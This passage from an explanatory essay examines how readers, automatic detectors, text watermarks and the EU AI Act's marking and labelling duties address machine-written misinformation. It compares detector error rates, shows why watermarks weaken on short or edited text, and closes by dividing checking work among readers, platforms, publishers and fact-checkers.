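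The evidence since 2023 supports them on quality, at least for news items. It also supports them on personal data, which added less than half a point to a chatbot's persuasiveness on a 100-point scale. Their argument about quantity is harder to apply to a hundred reworded posts that make a fringe opinion look popular, since readers may see these posts without looking for them. It also doesn't address long conversations with chatbots, which change opinions more than a written message does. If they are right about demand, training the general public is poorly targeted, because most people see little misinformation and many of those who see a lot of it want it.

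Others worry more about the distrust that warnings produce. If 1% of items are false and a campaign makes our reader reject 80% of falsehoods instead of 70%, without making them better at telling true from false, they would reject nearly 120 more true items for every extra falsehood they caught. Tiredness also makes people more likely to reject what they read. In the experiment by Loth and colleagues, participants increasingly answered "fake" after about 30 items, although few people got that far.

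Roozenbeek and colleagues distinguish healthy scepticism from cynicism, which is associated with lower trust in news media generally, and note that people who spread conspiracy theories also tell others to "do your own research". They add that the side effect of distrust doesn't seem to extend to information that is obviously true. The risk of distrust is a strong argument against campaigns that only warn people, but a weaker one against teaching people how to check a story, because checking can lead them to believe it.

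Loth and colleagues would rather not rely on readers to detect machine text. They recommend cryptographic provenance, in which software attaches a signed history to a piece of content when someone creates it, using a standard such as C2PA. This is appealing because the producer does the work once, whereas every reader has to make their own judgement. Their data support relying on readers slightly more than their conclusion suggests, since people who said they were familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). The larger problem with their recommendation is that they studied text, while Origin Lens, the provenance tool some of them have built, is for images.

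### Automatic detectors

Software is much better than ordinary readers at telling whether a machine wrote a text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews. They also tested the detectors on matching passages by each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

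Of the commercial detectors, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human-written news articles as machine-written, and GPTZero flagged 1%. Both missed fewer than 2% of each AI model's articles. The free detector, a version of an older model called RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 78% of the human-written articles.

The difference between false positive rates of 0.08% and 1% matters more when machine-written text is rare. If machines had written 1% of a collection of news articles, about 93% of the articles Pangram flagged would be machine-written, compared with 50% for GPTZero and 1.4% for an untrained reader who is right 59% of the time. A panel of expert readers can match good software, but nobody could hire enough of them to screen a platform.

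The test favored the detectors in some ways. Each passage was written entirely by a human or entirely by a model. Jabarian and Imas also chose the best cut-off for each detector and genre using the same passages they then used to measure its errors. Pangram's cut-off ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, and someone checking an unfamiliar text has to choose one without this tuning. Pangram still did well with fixed cut-offs, and it remained largely accurate on passages under 50 words and against software that disguises machine text. The other detectors were less dependable in these cases. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular public audits.

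Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, are more doubtful, largely because they consider text that combines human and machine writing. People edit what a model writes, have it translate or polish their own work, and mix the two. Detectors become less accurate the more a person has revised the text. Some have also wrongly flagged the work of non-native English writers more often than that of other writers. They conclude that a detector's result should serve as a reference but shouldn't settle a case.

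Both papers can be right. Suppose a resident writes an objection to the new parking charges in Polish and has a model translate it into English. A detector might correctly flag the English text as machine-written, but a moderator who then deleted it as propaganda would silence a real person with a legitimate complaint. But when a platform is looking for a thousand accounts that post machine-written text about the same subject, a detector's results are very useful evidence, because the decision doesn't depend on any single post.

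### Marking text at the source

The company that runs a model can also mark its output. An image file can carry signed metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture, but the law firm PLMJ notes that plain text can't. Anyone who copies a paragraph into a message also leaves behind any metadata in the original file. A watermark in text therefore has to be in the choice of words.

In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A reader notices nothing. Software that has the key counts the favoured words, which make up about half of any unmarked text. Suppose, with invented figures, that the watermark raises their share to 65%:

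| Text | Favoured words | How often unmarked text would score as high by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 130 | Less than once in 50,000 |
| 200 words, half of them later replaced | 115 | About once in 50 |
| 20 words | 13 | About once in 8 |

A watermark can work well on a long, unedited article, but it is nearly useless on a short post. Geng and Poibeau note that editing the text, which is easy, may greatly weaken the watermark. Someone running a covert campaign can also use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and leave out the watermark.

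Signatures are more promising when publishers use them to vouch for their own work. Readers can then confirm that a statement really appeared in a newspaper, and the method doesn't require propagandists to cooperate. But a signature only proves where a text came from, not that it is true, and DC Weekly could have signed its articles too.

### What European law now requires

The EU's AI Act now requires some disclosure of machine-written text. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, its marking and labelling duties began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

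The first duty requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and to give people a way to detect the mark. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) interpret this as a service for people who choose to check. The mark does not help a reader who scrolls past a post without wondering about it.

The Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted a voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signatories must watermark free-form passages of more than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), according to Freshfields, another law firm. That is roughly 150 English words, longer than most social media posts. Signatories must also let the public check whether content came from their own system, according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards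 for news media. Until the companies share a detector, someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text may have to try several detectors.

According to Slaughter and May, the code makes detecting AI content that has lost its mark optional, on the grounds that the tools are too immature. That judgment seems too pessimistic about the best commercial detectors on long, unedited text, but reasonable for short or edited text.

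Under the second duty, deployers (those who use AI in their work) must visibly label machine-written or machine-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission gives the example of a newspaper website's AI-written summary of an article about a town council's decision. A summary that a chatbot writes for one user doesn't count as published.

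The labelling requirement has a large exception. Text needs no label if someone has reviewed it or an editor controls it, provided that a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer has to check the facts, not just the grammar, and the exception no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites the text after the review. The identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation should also be easy to find.

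Under these rules, a label mainly shows that no responsible person checked the text. That is more useful to readers than knowing a machine was involved, and it avoids penalising newspapers that use AI carefully. But a missing label could mean that a person wrote the text, an editor checked it, the rules don't apply, or the publisher is breaking them. A covert operation could more easily fool readers who had learned to treat unlabelled text as checked. The contact details may help more, because they give a lateral reader somewhere to start.

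The Act's duty on AI literacy offers readers even less. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, softened this to a duty to take measures that support staff's AI literacy, on the grounds that the stricter version didn't suit every company and burdened small ones. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had wanted to drop the companies' duty, but Parliament refused.

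The amended article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, but it doesn't require any individual to reach a set level of AI literacy. If the water company uses a model to write to residents, it must support the training of the employee who uses the model, but it doesn't have to teach residents how to read the letter. Schools and public campaigns are still left to governments, although the regulation mentions frameworks for teaching AI literacy in schools that governments could draw on.

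### Dividing the work

Readers can't screen everything they see. Constant suspicion is wasteful given the base rates, and people don't keep it up anyway. Nor can they be expected to recognise machine text, notice that one operation runs a hundred accounts, or look up 25 claims in a single conversation. But platforms have the data to find connected accounts and can run detectors across millions of posts, and publishers can check a text before anyone reads it.

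Fact-checkers can save readers repeated work. If 10,000 residents each spent two minutes checking the rumour about the water meters, that would take 333 hours, and many would be misled by the planted websites. One journalist could ring the water company and a doctor in an afternoon and publish the answer. The answer would still have to reach people and, like the debunking in the tax experiment, it probably wouldn't undo the rumour completely.

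Readers can do some things that no platform can do for them. A resident knows, for example, whether the local library is open. People also know which stories they are about to act on, and can take two minutes to find out who is behind one before they change a medicine, send money or forward it to family. They can decide which newspapers, doctors and officials have earned their trust, and consult them. These tasks need little skill at judging prose, so better machine writing makes them only slightly harder.
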